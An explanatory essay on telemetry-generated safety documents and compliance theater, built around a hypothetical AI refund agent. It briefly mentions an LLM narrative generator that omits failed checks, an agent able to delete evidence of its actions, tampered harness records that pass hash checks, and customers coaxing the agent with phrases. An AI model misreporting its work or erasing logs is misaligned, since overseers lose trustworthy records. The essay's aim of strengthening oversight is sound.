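# Safety documents generated from system telemetry: oversight or compliance theater?

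## What these documents are for and when they become theater

Organizations that run systems capable of doing harm, such as aircraft, chemical plants and payment networks, keep written records of what could go wrong, what has gone wrong and why they consider the remaining danger acceptable. People used to write nearly all of these records. Software can now produce many of them from telemetry, the data a running system automatically records about what it does. A generator is software that turns telemetry into a document, or into a verdict in one. It may be a short script or a large language model.

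Some generated documents help people find and reduce danger, while others that can look identical on the page only make a system appear supervised. The second kind is commonly called compliance theater.

### A customer-service agent

Suppose a company runs an AI customer-service agent, a language model connected to the company's own software. The agent handles 300,000 tasks a month, and in some of them it issues a refund or changes a customer's account. An ordinary mistake costs the company a little money, but a bad one could give a stranger access to a customer's account. Nobody can read that many conversations, so managers learn most of what they know about the agent's behavior from records.

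### From raw event to safety case

Telemetry comes first. Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026), in *Traccia*, describe a platform that builds compliance evidence from it, and they sort telemetry into logs (records of single events), metrics (quantities measured over time, such as cost or delay) and traces, which link the events of one task in order. Many systems also send alerts when a quantity crosses a limit. One line from the agent's log might look like this:

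> 3 Nov 2026, 14:07:22 | task 88213 | issue_refund | order 5521 | $180 | approval: none | result: success

Engineers read such lines to decide whether something has broken and what to repair. This one does not show whether the customer was owed the money, because "success" means only that the payment system accepted the command. Recording an action also does not prevent it, which is why Naik and colleagues call monitoring descriptive and governance prescriptive.

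An incident log is the record of events that someone, or some program, has judged to have caused harm or come close to it:

> **INC-014, 3 Nov 2026** The agent refunded order 5521 twice, $180 each time, after the customer reopened the chat. The duplicate happened because the agent did not look for an earlier refund. Finance found the $180 loss at month-end. The payments team owns the incident.

Engineers and their managers use it to choose what to fix first, and whether to restrict the agent in the meantime.

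A risk register is a list of known risks with their likelihood, severity, safeguards and owners. It also has room for harms that have not happened yet. The US standards agency gives a template in NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), and a shortened entry on that model could run:

> R-07. The agent pays a refund that is not due. Likelihood: moderate. Severity: moderate. Response: the payment system blocks a second refund on one order unless a person approves it. Owner: head of payments. Status: safeguard due 1 December.

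In NIST's scheme, the registers for individual systems feed into a register for the whole enterprise. Senior executives read the enterprise register when they allocate budgets and decide whether to continue, delay or cancel a project.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. NIST suggests adding it to the register once somebody has reassessed the risk, perhaps beside a target level. A residual-risk statement puts it into words:

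> With the safeguard for R-07 in place, a second refund on one order now needs approval, but false claims of a lost parcel still get through. The remaining risk has low likelihood and moderate severity, and the head of payments accepts it until 31 March 2027.

A named manager decides whether to accept the remaining risk, pay for another safeguard, or stop the agent from issuing refunds.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In miniature:

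> Claim: the agent can safely issue refunds of up to $200 without human approval. Argument: the payment system, which the agent cannot alter, enforces the limit and rejects repeat refunds. Evidence: the payment-system test of 2 December, the November incident log, and residual-risk statement R-07.

The manager who decides whether to release the agent should be the first to read the safety document. An auditor reads it to decide whether to vouch for the company's controls. In some industries a regulator reads it too. Petrochemical plant operators, for example, have to submit a safety case to the authority that oversees them (Sujan et al., 2016). The regulator can then let the plant run or demand changes.

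The double refund began as a log line and has since become an incident, then a risk, then a piece of evidence. Each step leaves out details of the event, which makes the later documents short enough to use. It also means that the people with the most authority read the least detailed account of it.

### The case for generating them

A document written by hand starts going out of date as soon as its author finishes it. *Governance-as-Code* (2026), a paper on turning the EU AI Act's technical requirements into executable checks, argues that model cards (short public descriptions of a model) and similar forms capture a system at one moment and cannot detect when the running system departs from the description. The paper also notes that their designers meant them to inform readers, not to block releases. The US Department of War gave much the same reason in *Department of War Announces New Cybersecurity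 Risk Management Construct* (2025) for replacing a framework that relied on static checklists and "snapshot in time" assessments with automated, continuous monitoring. The announcement states an intention and reports no results.

Generating documents automatically also saves staff time. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026), which presents the design of a platform that turns telemetry into board reports and audit papers, describes how staff used to take screenshots of cloud consoles and file them for the auditor, typically spending more than a hundred hours on each audit. Any change to the system between the screenshot and the audit could make the evidence wrong. People who assemble evidence in the weeks before an audit also have every reason to show the system at its best, while a generator that runs every night also covers the weeks when the system is in worse order.

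The same platform can also find AI systems that no author would have known to document. It scans traces for systems missing from the company's register, enters each one as pending review and assigns an administrator to look at it. This is a real improvement over asking each team what it runs, but it still misses any system that sends no traces to the monitored services. Bandara and colleagues therefore go too far in thinking that it eliminates unknown systems as a category.

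Traccia attaches a cryptographic hash to its evidence packages, a short fingerprint computed from the content that stops matching if anyone changes a character. This makes it hard to edit the evidence later without being noticed, but it doesn't reveal missing events. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) separates integrity from completeness because a log with every signature intact can still lack an event that nobody recorded.

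The argument I would expect a safety engineer to care about most concerns what people prefer not to write.

 

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote common legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later lose them a lawsuit. Where no rule requires documentation, they argue, companies will tend to suppress it. Where the law requires it and courts or the public can inspect it, a developer has a reason to manage the risks well. Telemetry that a system records by default takes the choice of whether to document a problem away from the engineer, but someone still chooses what the system records and how long the company keeps it.

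### The case against

Most of the evidence against automation comes from documents that people wrote by hand. On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire in the air over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a talk to engineers by the judge who led the inquiry, describes how the aircraft's safety case was produced. The manufacturers wrote it for several hundred thousand pounds. It left 40% of the risks open or badly mitigated, including the fatal one, and officials signed it off during a slide presentation. Very few people at the aircraft's home base knew the safety case existed.

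Haddon-Cave called this "paper safety", and automation could worsen several of the faults he listed, most obviously excessive length. Consultants padded safety cases partly to justify their invoices, but their hours cost money, which limited the padding. A generator removes that limit. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, that a large volume of irrelevant and incorrect documentation can be worse than none, because risk can build up unnoticed behind what looks like disclosure.

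Automation may also remove the part of writing these documents that made people safer. Haddon-Cave wanted the safety case to be an aid to thinking. He cited an earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, at which senior executives said they had been surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions were. An engineer who has to explain in writing why the agent cannot pay a refund twice may realize while writing that it can, and that opportunity is lost when a generator fills in the field.

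These documents can also give false comfort. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), on human oversight of AI systems, cautions that the mere presence of overseers can create an illusion of control. Some survey evidence points the same way. Hodge (2026) writes in *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* that compliance teams which skip checks on AI-generated work are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine. This is a correlation, and teams that skip checks may well be careless in other ways that lead to fines.

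None of this makes generated documents worse than handwritten ones. The Nimrod paperwork was expensive and written entirely by people. Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, and he recommended keeping them but making them shorter and having front-line staff help write them. Automation lowers the cost of producing a safety case, so a company can now produce a bad one every night.

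### Two questions that define theater

A safety document is compliance theater if it would be the same even if the system were unsafe, or if no one would act differently because of it. One way to test for both is to plant a fault and check whether it appears in the document and whether anyone responds.

A monthly report on the agent might include the line "No critical refund incidents". If the generator prints that line unless a critical alert has fired, and nobody wrote an alert for double refunds, the line will be the same whether the month had no double refunds or a thousand. Even with a thousand, it may be true under the company's definition of "critical".

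To avoid this, Zhao and colleagues propose that a claim about an agent should specify, before anyone looks at the records, the policy, the actions and period covered, the records needed to decide the claim, who writes those records, and the rule for deciding. "Our agent is safe" fails this test because it specifies none of these. A claim that every refund in November met a given policy can be supported, contradicted, or undecidable because a necessary record is missing. A generator that cannot report the last two verdicts produces compliance theater, even if its data is good.

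An accurate document may still lead to no action. The generator might correctly raise R-07 to "high" and email the register to an inbox that nobody opens. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) addresses this by defining "continuous assurance" to include sending the information to a responsible owner as well as collecting it, but the owner may still not act on it. Kroll and colleagues hold that a document is at most a talisman unless it is part of a practice through which people work out designs, releases and responses to incidents.

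Inaction alone does not prove theater, though. If the November report is clean and everyone carries on, the report has served its purpose, provided that a bad one would have led someone to suspend refunds. The worst kind of document is one that people rely on even though it would look the same whether or not the system had problems. An unread report wastes some money, but a report that always comes out clean adds to the danger if it persuades a manager to raise the refund limit.

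AI Trust OS produces some compliance narratives that come close to theater and a task list that does not, so it makes little sense to judge the software as a whole. A language model writes these narratives, and it receives only the checks that the system passed. When the check that personal data is removed from logs fails, the narrative omits the evidence for that safeguard, and a reader without last month's copy could easily miss the omission. The same failure also opens a task with an owner, a severity and a follow-up check, and the platform's executive reports include critical gaps.

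Documents seldom start out as theater, but a risk register can drift toward it without anyone intending it. Power (2016), in *The artefacts of risk management*, contrasts checklists that pilots and surgeons use close to the moment of decision with records that let others judge performance later. Risk registers sit on the boundary between the two. Power adds that in many studies people attend as much to protecting their own reputations as to the risk itself, and build defensible audit trails that may increase the overall danger.

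### Theater, fraud and honest error

Fraud requires someone to know that a document is false and want readers to believe it. An employee who deletes the double refunds from the incident log, or enters approvals that nobody gave, is committing fraud. Theater can occur without false statements or an intent to deceive. Kroll and colleagues describe symbolic compliance that arises for benign reasons, such as not wanting to look like an underperformer, and disclosure that organizations use deliberately to obscure risk. There is no sharp line between the deliberate kind and fraud, and a court would want to know what the people involved knew.

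An honest error is a failure in a document that normally reflects danger. For example, a time-zone bug might make the generator skip one night's refunds, leaving INC-014 out of the log. The payments team, which uses the log every week, would notice that the log's totals don't match the bank's and have the bug fixed. If nobody used the log, the bug could remain for years.

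## Turning system events into an incident log

INC-014, the double refund, got into the incident log because someone in finance noticed $180 missing at month-end. The agent's telemetry had recorded both payments as successes. To catch the second payment on the day it was made, a log generator would have had to carry it through eight steps. Engineers instrument the system, the system records events, and software filters them and groups related ones. Then a person or program classifies each case by severity, decides which cases get attention (triage), writes an entry and eventually closes it. An event can drop out at any step, usually under a rule that the log's readers did not choose and may not know about.

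### From instrument to alert

Engineers instrument a system by adding code that records chosen events. They choose the events before they know how the system will fail, and mostly for debugging. The agent's log line has fields for the order, the amount and the approval but none for the customer's story about a lost parcel, so no later step can tell a false story from a true one. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examines 156 serious incidents in a Microsoft service that runs language models, and lists missing telemetry and badly configured alerts among the reasons for late detection.

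The system then has to save what the instruments emit. To limit storage costs, a company may keep only a sample of its traces or delete them after a few weeks. Records can also be lost in software the company didn't write. An agent runs inside a harness, the code that calls tools for the model and records what happened. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If a model sends several, the harness rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Hearsay* that tool calls were missing from 19 of 28 SWE-agent records in one set of runs, either for this reason or because the harness had rejected a call's arguments. The records contained nothing false, but they didn't show that calls were missing.

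Filtering comes next, because the raw volume is far more than people can read. *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a large internet company where engineers had written 200,000 alert rules for more than 200 systems. Most of the systems each averaged at least 200 alerts a minute, or 288,000 a day. Some produced tens of thousands of alerts a day without any failure, often because someone had set a threshold too low or because a machine restarted every night on schedule. The company tended to treat a rule as valid forever once an engineer had written it.

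Yu and colleagues built a filter that removes about 95% of these alerts. It adds an artificial alert that fires every minute, then learns to treat system alerts that keep appearing alongside it as noise. This makes sense for alerts caused by a badly set threshold, but a fault that never stops would produce the same pattern. If the refund agent had paid duplicates constantly since its launch, the alert for duplicates would also keep appearing alongside the artificial one. The 95% figure doesn't measure how many of the removed alerts pointed to real faults.

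### Twenty unauthorized refunds

Suppose that in one month the agent pays 20 refunds that company policy did not allow. Two rates determine how many of them the generator flags. Coverage is the share of the system's activity that telemetry records at all, here 90% of 300,000 tasks. The detection rate is the share of recorded dangerous events that the generator recognizes as dangerous, here 70%. The expected number of correct alerts is

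20 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 12.6

The generator also raises false alarms. Even if it wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless tasks, there are a great many harmless tasks:

| | Unauthorized refunds | Harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Happened | 20 | 299,980 |
| Telemetry recorded (90%) | 18 | about 270,000 |
| Generator flagged | 12.6 (70%) | about 270 (0.1%) |

That makes about 283 alerts, of which 12.6, or 4.5%, are real. Most are false, even though the generator is right about 99.9% of harmless tasks, because recorded harmless tasks outnumber recorded bad refunds by 15,000 to one. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 21,000 harmless tasks.

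Of the 7.4 bad refunds that the generator is expected to miss, two left no record, so improving the generator would not catch them. The other 5.4 were recorded, but the generator would not flag them. The calculation assumes that bad refunds are as likely as any other task to leave a record. But a fraudster who found a channel that nobody had instrumented would keep using it. If ten of the 20 bad refunds went through such a channel, the expected number of correct alerts would fall to seven.

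The number of alerts is also a poor measure of danger. If unauthorized refunds doubled to 40, the total would rise from about 283 to about 295, and ordinary monthly variation in false alarms could easily hide that increase. The company also cannot work out the 20 or the 70% from its own log. It would need a second source of information or deliberately planted faults.

Published false-alarm figures can look much better than this. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11.0% of monitor-raised incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services were false alarms, against 3.8% in its other cloud services. But those percentages are shares of incident tickets, and a monitor may open a ticket only after a large disturbance. One monitor in the study fires when more than 4% of calls fail over an hour. Such a rule has few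 chances to be wrong because it makes one judgment about a whole hour's traffic. It would not fire for 20 bad refunds in 300,000 tasks, which is less than 0.01%.

### Grouping, severity and triage

Grouping software merges alerts that share an attribute, such as an order number, a server or the minute they occurred. This can keep one duplicate refund from appearing three times because the agent, the payment system and the bank each raised an alert. It may also merge a thousand duplicate refunds caused by one bug into a single incident. Both one and a thousand are defensible counts, so the number of incidents in a log depends partly on which attribute someone chose for grouping.

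Ranganathan and colleagues used a severity scale that runs from 0 (worst) to 4, with an extra level, 2.5, for incidents that were as harmful as a 2 but that staff resolved during business hours. A reader who assumed that 2.5 meant less harm than 2 would misread 27 of the 156 incidents. When an incident had several causes, the researchers filed it under the one that appeared first in the summary, so the statistics on causes depend a little on the order in which engineers listed them.

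Labels also determine what people can find later. Pulkkinen, Lindholm and Nenonen (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Safety Observation Classification*, checked 1,988 safety observations that workers at a Finnish scaffolding company had filed under nine headings. The workers classified familiar hazards well but filed only 62% of the weather hazards under "Weather conditions". The researchers then had Microsoft's Copilot classify 100 of the observations. They preferred the worker's label in 33 cases and Copilot's in 21. The worker's and Copilot's labels matched in another 21, and in the rest either both were acceptable or neither was. The test was small, and Copilot, a general-purpose tool, did not know all of the trade's vocabulary.

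Triage has the largest effect on the finished log. At ten minutes each, the 283 refund alerts would take 47 hours to review. Reviewers who check every alert against the order history, and make no mistakes, will log 12 or 13 entries. Reviewers who have time for only the first 60 will log about three. If the company automatically closes alerts on refunds under $200, and the agent needs approval for anything larger, the log may be empty. All of these logs describe the same month, and every entry in them is accurate. A manager who compared 13 entries in October with three in November might conclude that the agent had improved, when the reviewers had just had less time to review alerts.

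Cases selected by a sensible triage rule can still be a poor sample of the whole. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre received 1,164 incident reports in the first three months of 2026 and sent 77 of them for specialist support because they might matter nationally, according to NCSC's *Quarter One Cyber Security Insights* (2026). This is a reasonable use of scarce specialists, but the specialists' files would give a misleading picture of everyday online fraud.

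Sometimes no one person chose the rule. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on using AI agents to triage security alerts, describes earlier systems that learn from analysts' past decisions and automatically close alerts that look benign. If analysts had habitually closed duplicate-refund alerts unread, such a system would learn to do the same, even though nobody had decided that duplicate refunds don't matter.

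### Writing and closing the entry

A generator can easily fill in the time, the amount and the affected service, but the cause is harder. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models diagnose cloud failures, draws on 950 incident reports from five cloud services. All the reports have a severity, a start time and an end time, but 39 have no cause. Even a completed cause field may hold a guess, because one symptom can have several causes, as Chen and colleagues found. Strange output from a model, for instance, may come from faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a bug or a customer's misuse. The log lines for INC-014 show two refunds, but someone had to investigate before they could add to the entry that the agent never looked for an earlier refund.

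The entry can also close before anyone investigates. In Chen and colleagues' sample of severe incidents, 19.7% ended when the service recovered by itself, including cases where the monitor stopped detecting anything abnormal. If the generator closes an entry whenever the alert stops, it will close these incidents with the cause still in place.

Closing an entry records the second of the two timestamps used to calculate time-to-repair, probably the most common automatic measure of incidents. *DrP* (2025), a paper on Meta's platform for investigating incidents, calculates it as the time from detection to resolution. A company that detects its problems late can therefore still have a short time-to-repair. If finance found the double refund on 30 November and the payments team blocked repeat refunds the next day, the time-to-repair is one day, even though the agent had been able to pay customers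 twice for at least four weeks.

The end time of an incident is no easier to determine. During a disruption at Amazon's cloud service in October 2025, the software company HubSpot moved scheduled emails, data imports and other background jobs to a backup queue. *Service Health Engineering for Distributed Systems* (2026) reports that these jobs stayed degraded after Amazon's services had recovered, so Amazon's end time would have been too early for HubSpot's customers. End times can also be missing. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of AI outages, compares outages with undisturbed periods. Four cloud disruptions from late April 2026 had no verified end, and treating them as still in progress left every later outage without enough undisturbed periods for comparison.

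Even with good timestamps, duration is a poor guide to harm. Verica, which runs an open database of incident reports, found in 2022 that duration and severity were not correlated. Chen and colleagues' data suggest one reason. High-severity incidents took longer to mitigate than medium ones, but low-severity incidents took longest because engineers left them waiting. A team that deals with the worst problems first can therefore end up with a longer average mitigation time. In the conference talk *Incident Management Metrics That Matter* (2025), reliability engineers de Vesine and Luck warn that time-to-recovery and raw incident counts give managers "spurious insights and perverse incentives".

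The repair may also remain undone after an entry is closed. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (Pope and Sillito, 2026) traced what followed 477 incident reports published by Wikimedia, the organization behind Wikipedia. The reports proposed 1,362 follow-up actions, and 411 of these (30%) had no link to a task or a code change. Engineers may have carried out some of the 411 anyway, but a generator that relies on links could not detect this. Wikimedia completed most of the traceable work. Engineers gave this work high priority, but the typical post-incident change still took more than twice as long as other changes.

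### Tamper-evident logs

Someone who wants the record to look better can edit it at any stage. The usual protection is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash, or fingerprint, of the entire previous entry. If somebody changes the refund for task 88213 from $180 to $18, that entry's hash no longer matches the copy in the next entry. To hide the change, the forger has to recompute every later entry in the log.

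A forger who controls the whole log can recompute all of it, so the chain needs protection from outside. An append-only log accepts new entries but no edits or deletions, and write-once storage enforces that restriction. It helps most when the monitored system can only send events to the storage, not change what is there. Otherwise an agent that can run commands on its own server may be able to delete the evidence of what it did. The company can also regularly give the latest fingerprint to an outsider, which makes any later rewriting visible. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) publish fingerprints of batches of entries on a public blockchain for $2.30 per 100,000 events. Their system detected every edit, deletion and reordering they tried. They consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits. An outsider may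 want more, because *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log still requires trust in the operator who runs it.

All of this shows that nobody has altered an entry since the system wrote it, but the entry may have been false from the start. Dai and colleagues modified a harness so that it left the model's reply out of 14 records and inserted a sentence the model never wrote into 14 others. All 28 records still passed the harness's own hash-chain check. Events may also be missing from the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their goals, and that their system can offer no guarantee about anything written after an attacker has taken over the machine.

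Checking whether a log is complete requires a second record from a different source. In a teaching example by Zhao and colleagues, an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the company's mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have been using the same account. Comparing the records doesn't show which of these happened, but the log alone would not have revealed the discrepancy.

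Dai and colleagues tested the same idea on real agent runs. They kept a separate record of the traffic between harness and model and of the processes the harness started. They then compared this record with the harness's own, checking each against the other. With the rules fixed in advance, the comparison detected 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider could check this way. The refund agent's owner could do so more easily, because the payment system already keeps its own list of refunds. Comparing that list with the agent's log every night would reveal any refund missing from the log.

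### What telemetry leaves out

Some harm happens outside the systems the company monitors. If the agent resets a customer's password for a stranger, telemetry records a successful reset, and the customer discovers the theft elsewhere. Near misses often leave no trace because a person prevented the harm. If a support worker overhears a colleague about to approve a fraudulent claim and speaks up, the system records no event. There will also be no alert for a hazard that nobody imagined, such as customers learning which phrases persuade the agent to pay.

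The Microsoft studies give some idea of how many incidents monitors miss. Ranganathan and colleagues found that monitoring detected about 74% of the serious incidents they studied from the spring of 2025. In Chen and colleagues' larger set, which ends in early 2024, engineers or customers reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of those in other cloud services. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from ones built for other software. Users were often the first to report bad answers, since a service can return nonsense without raising an error. Both studies count only incidents that somebody eventually noticed, so the true share that monitors missed is probably higher.

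Tests of log-reading software can hide the fact that some incidents leave no signal in the logs. *SLS-Bench* (2026), which scores summaries of incident logs, generates its logs from 90 published incident reports. It uses only reports that mention at least two signals specific enough to log. That requirement is fair for a test of summarizing, but it means the scores don't cover incidents that leave no signal.

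*Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department, checked whether cases of patient harm identified by independent reviewers appeared in the hospitals' own incident systems. About half were missing. TechTarget gives the figure as 49%, down from 86% in 2012, and reports that staff usually had not realized they should record the event. These systems depend heavily on people filing reports, so the percentage does not carry over to software. But software might miss events for a similar reason, because a generator also records only what fits somebody's definition of an incident.

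Companies can recover some of what telemetry misses by letting people add entries to the log. The refund company needs a form that finance staff, support workers and customers can use. The generator must not close their reports merely because no alert matches them, since none would have matched INC-014.

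## Calculating residual risk and keeping a risk register current

Entry R-07 in the refund company's risk register rates the likelihood and severity of refunds that are not due as "moderate". Someone chose those ratings in a meeting, and new telemetry doesn't change them. A generator could replace them with four figures, updated nightly: how often the event happens per task, how many tasks the agent handles (the exposure), how much harm each event does, and how well the safeguards are working.

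Some of these figures are much easier to get than others. Counting tasks is trivial. The event rate comes from the incident log, so it misses any event the log missed. The payment system records the $180 lost on a refund, but no log records what a customer loses when a stranger gets into their account, so a person has to estimate that.

Chemical plant engineers have worked on the same problem. Kalantarnia criticizes conventional risk assessment because it cannot use near misses to update its figures while a plant is operating. *Dynamic risk assessment using failure assessment and Bayesian theory* does this in a simulated case study of a tank of hazardous chemicals. Over the tank's lifetime, the failure frequency moved well away from the conventional estimate.

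### Updating an event rate

Dividing the number of events by the number of tasks gives a rate, but the result jumps around when events are few, and it ignores whatever the company knew beforehand. The gamma-Poisson rule deals with both problems. It assumes that events happen independently at a constant average rate, λ per task. The company expresses its earlier belief about λ as a gamma distribution with two parameters, *a* and *b*, which count roughly as *a* events seen in *b* earlier tasks. After *k* events in *n* new tasks, the average estimate of the rate is

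(a + k) / (b + n)

The rule is this simple because the chance of seeing *k* events is proportional to λ^k × e^(−nλ), and the gamma distribution is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ). Bayes' theorem multiplies the two, which adds the exponents and gives another gamma distribution that can be updated the same way with next month's data.

A training course from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, applies the rule to power plants that lose their outside electricity supply. Industry experience counts as 1.58 events in 43.96 years, or 0.036 a year. One plant has had one event in 9.2 years, about three times that rate. The rule combines these into 2.58 events in 53.16 years, or 0.049 a year, which is about a third higher than the industry rate.

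Suppose the refund company ran a trial before launch. Staff checked all 25,000 tasks and found one unauthorized refund, so *a* is 1 and *b* is 25,000. In November, the log recorded 13 unauthorized refunds in 300,000 tasks. The rule gives 14/325,000, or 4.3 per 100,000 tasks. This is too low because the log captures only about 63% of such refunds. Logging 300,000 tasks with 63% capture is equivalent to checking 189,000 tasks with full capture, so the better estimate is 14/214,000, or 6.5 per 100,000. The true figure, which the company cannot see, was 20 in 300,000, or 6.7 per 100,000.

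The same gamma distribution gives a 95% range of 3.6 to 10.4 per 100,000. The register should show this range, because otherwise a manager may read a rise from 6.5 to 8 as a deterioration when it could easily be chance. It should also show *a* and *b*, because counting three million faultless simulated conversations as earlier experience would lower the estimate to 0.4 per 100,000, even with November's 13 refunds still in the log.

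### Safeguards that stop working

A residual-risk figure is accurate only while the safeguard behind it works. Suppose ten of November's 20 unauthorized refunds were duplicates, and a new block on second refunds stops nine out of ten, so about one duplicate a month still gets through. If a software release accidentally switches the block off, the number rises back to about ten a month, and finance may not notice until month-end. A script that attempts a second refund on a dummy order every night would let the generator correct the register by morning.

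*An integrated framework for condition-informed probabilistic risk assessment* describes a method for industrial equipment that uses readings from a safeguard that wears out to update its probability of failure continuously. That probability is then used in calculating the chance of each accident. Something similar may be coming to computer security. In *Automating the RMF*, Teuscher (2025), a participant in a US government pilot for vetting cloud services, sees an opportunity to update residual risk automatically. The pilot's basic metric is whether each safeguard is in place.

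When an entry lists two safeguards, their miss rates can be multiplied only if the safeguards fail independently. If the block misses one duplicate in ten and a separate fraud check also misses one in ten, independent failures would let one in a hundred past both. But if both consult the same order history, a missing order defeats both. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, warn against assuming independence even when separate teams have developed the two components. One reason, which Littlewood and Strigini (1993) give in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that defeats one program is more likely than average to defeat the other.

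### Why multiplying scores misleads

Many registers use scores instead of rates. A team scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, multiplies the two and ranks its risks by the product. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains why the product has no meaning. The scores are ordinal, so they only show order. A 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplication requires quantities such as dollars or events per month, where 4 is twice 2.

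The ranking of two risks can depend entirely on how someone numbered the levels. On a scale of 1 to 5, a risk with the highest likelihood and the lowest severity scores 5 × 1 = 5. A risk with the second-lowest likelihood and medium severity scores 2 × 3 = 6, so it ranks higher. Krisper also lists a scale that doubles at each level (1, 2, 4, 8, 16). On that scale, the first risk scores 16 × 1 = 16 and the second scores 2 × 4 = 8, so the order reverses.

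A matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order without any multiplication. Krisper repeats an example from the risk analyst Anthony Cox and colleagues, in which one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, the first leak rates as a medium risk and the second as high. But the first spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

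Converting live data into scores also discards most of it. If "moderate" covers anything from five to 50 bad refunds a month, R-07 will get the same rating at six as at 48, then turn "high" at 51. A separate problem is that people can nudge a score across such a boundary.

Krisper would replace risk matrices with ranges and probability distributions. That may be too strict for a team that has no data yet and needs to sort 80 risks in an afternoon. Krisper also acknowledges that quantitative methods can overlook risks too. But matrices are not especially easy to read. The Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix* reports a test in which members of the public compared risks using a redesigned matrix, with larger cells for larger risks. They got 11 of 18 questions right, which the Centre counted as a success. A company that already has counts and dollar amounts gains little by turning them into scores.

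### A severe failure that nobody has recorded

The worst events may not appear in the log at all. If a log of 300,000 tasks has no case of the agent giving a stranger access to a customer's account, the true rate of that failure may still be above zero.

If each task independently fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* tasks is (1 − p)^n. To get a 95% upper bound, find the *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

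(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when *p* is small. The resulting bound is about 3 divided by the number of tasks, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 300,000 tasks, the bound is 1 in 100,000.

At that rate the agent would give away three accounts in an average month, but about one month in 20 would still have none by chance. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some surgeons were claiming zero deaths or complications in their series of operations.

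The rule assumes that the log would contain every failure. Let *c* be the capture probability, coverage multiplied by detection rate. A task then adds a failure to the log with probability *pc*, not *p*, and the same derivation gives

p ≈ 3/(nc)

| Capture probability *c* | Upper bound per 100,000 tasks | Failures in an average month at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.63 (90% coverage × 70% detection) | 1.6 | 4.8 |
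| 0.045 (90% coverage × 5% detection) | 22 | 67 |
| unknown | no bound | no bound |

A detection rate of 5% is plausible here because a password reset for a stranger looks much like any other reset. Unread alerts reduce *c* further. If reviewers can read only one alert in five, a *c* of 0.63 becomes 0.126, and the bound rises to about 8 per 100,000.

When *c* is unknown, the clean record does not support any bound, because a generator that cannot detect account takeovers would also report none in 300 million tasks.

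Medical researchers face the same difficulty. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing evidence of harm, advises readers who see a claim of "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, on drug safety, cites regulatory guidance against estimating how common a side effect is from the reports people send in, because nobody knows what share of cases those reports represent. The guidance recommends the rule of three instead, which can cause a side effect that never appeared in the trials to be listed as more common than it is.

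An upper bound can mislead when people treat it as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes one author's newborn daughter, who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after the test had given about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three for the test's false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. Using an average estimate of that rate, which also drew on medical experts' knowledge of the test, gave 5.3%. The cautious figure for the test had made the illness look about a third as likely. In a risk register, the upper bound is useful for checking whether the record rules out an intolerable rate, but the average is the right figure for calculating expected losses.

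### What breaks the calculation

All of these formulas assume that tasks are independent draws from an unchanging process. If the company switches to a new language model on 21 November, only the last 100,000 tasks of the month come from the agent it now runs. With *c* at 0.63, the bound rises from 1.6 back to 4.8 per 100,000. A company that changes models every few weeks never accumulates much evidence about any of them. Even a bug fix can add a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system.

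Changing use has a similar effect. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. An agent that did well in November may get different requests in the January returns season, or after the company starts selling abroad. Counting each kind of task separately helps, but it reduces *n* for each count. If only 3,000 of the 300,000 tasks were password resets, and only resets can give the wrong person access to an account, a log with no failures would bound the risk at 1 in 1,000 resets.

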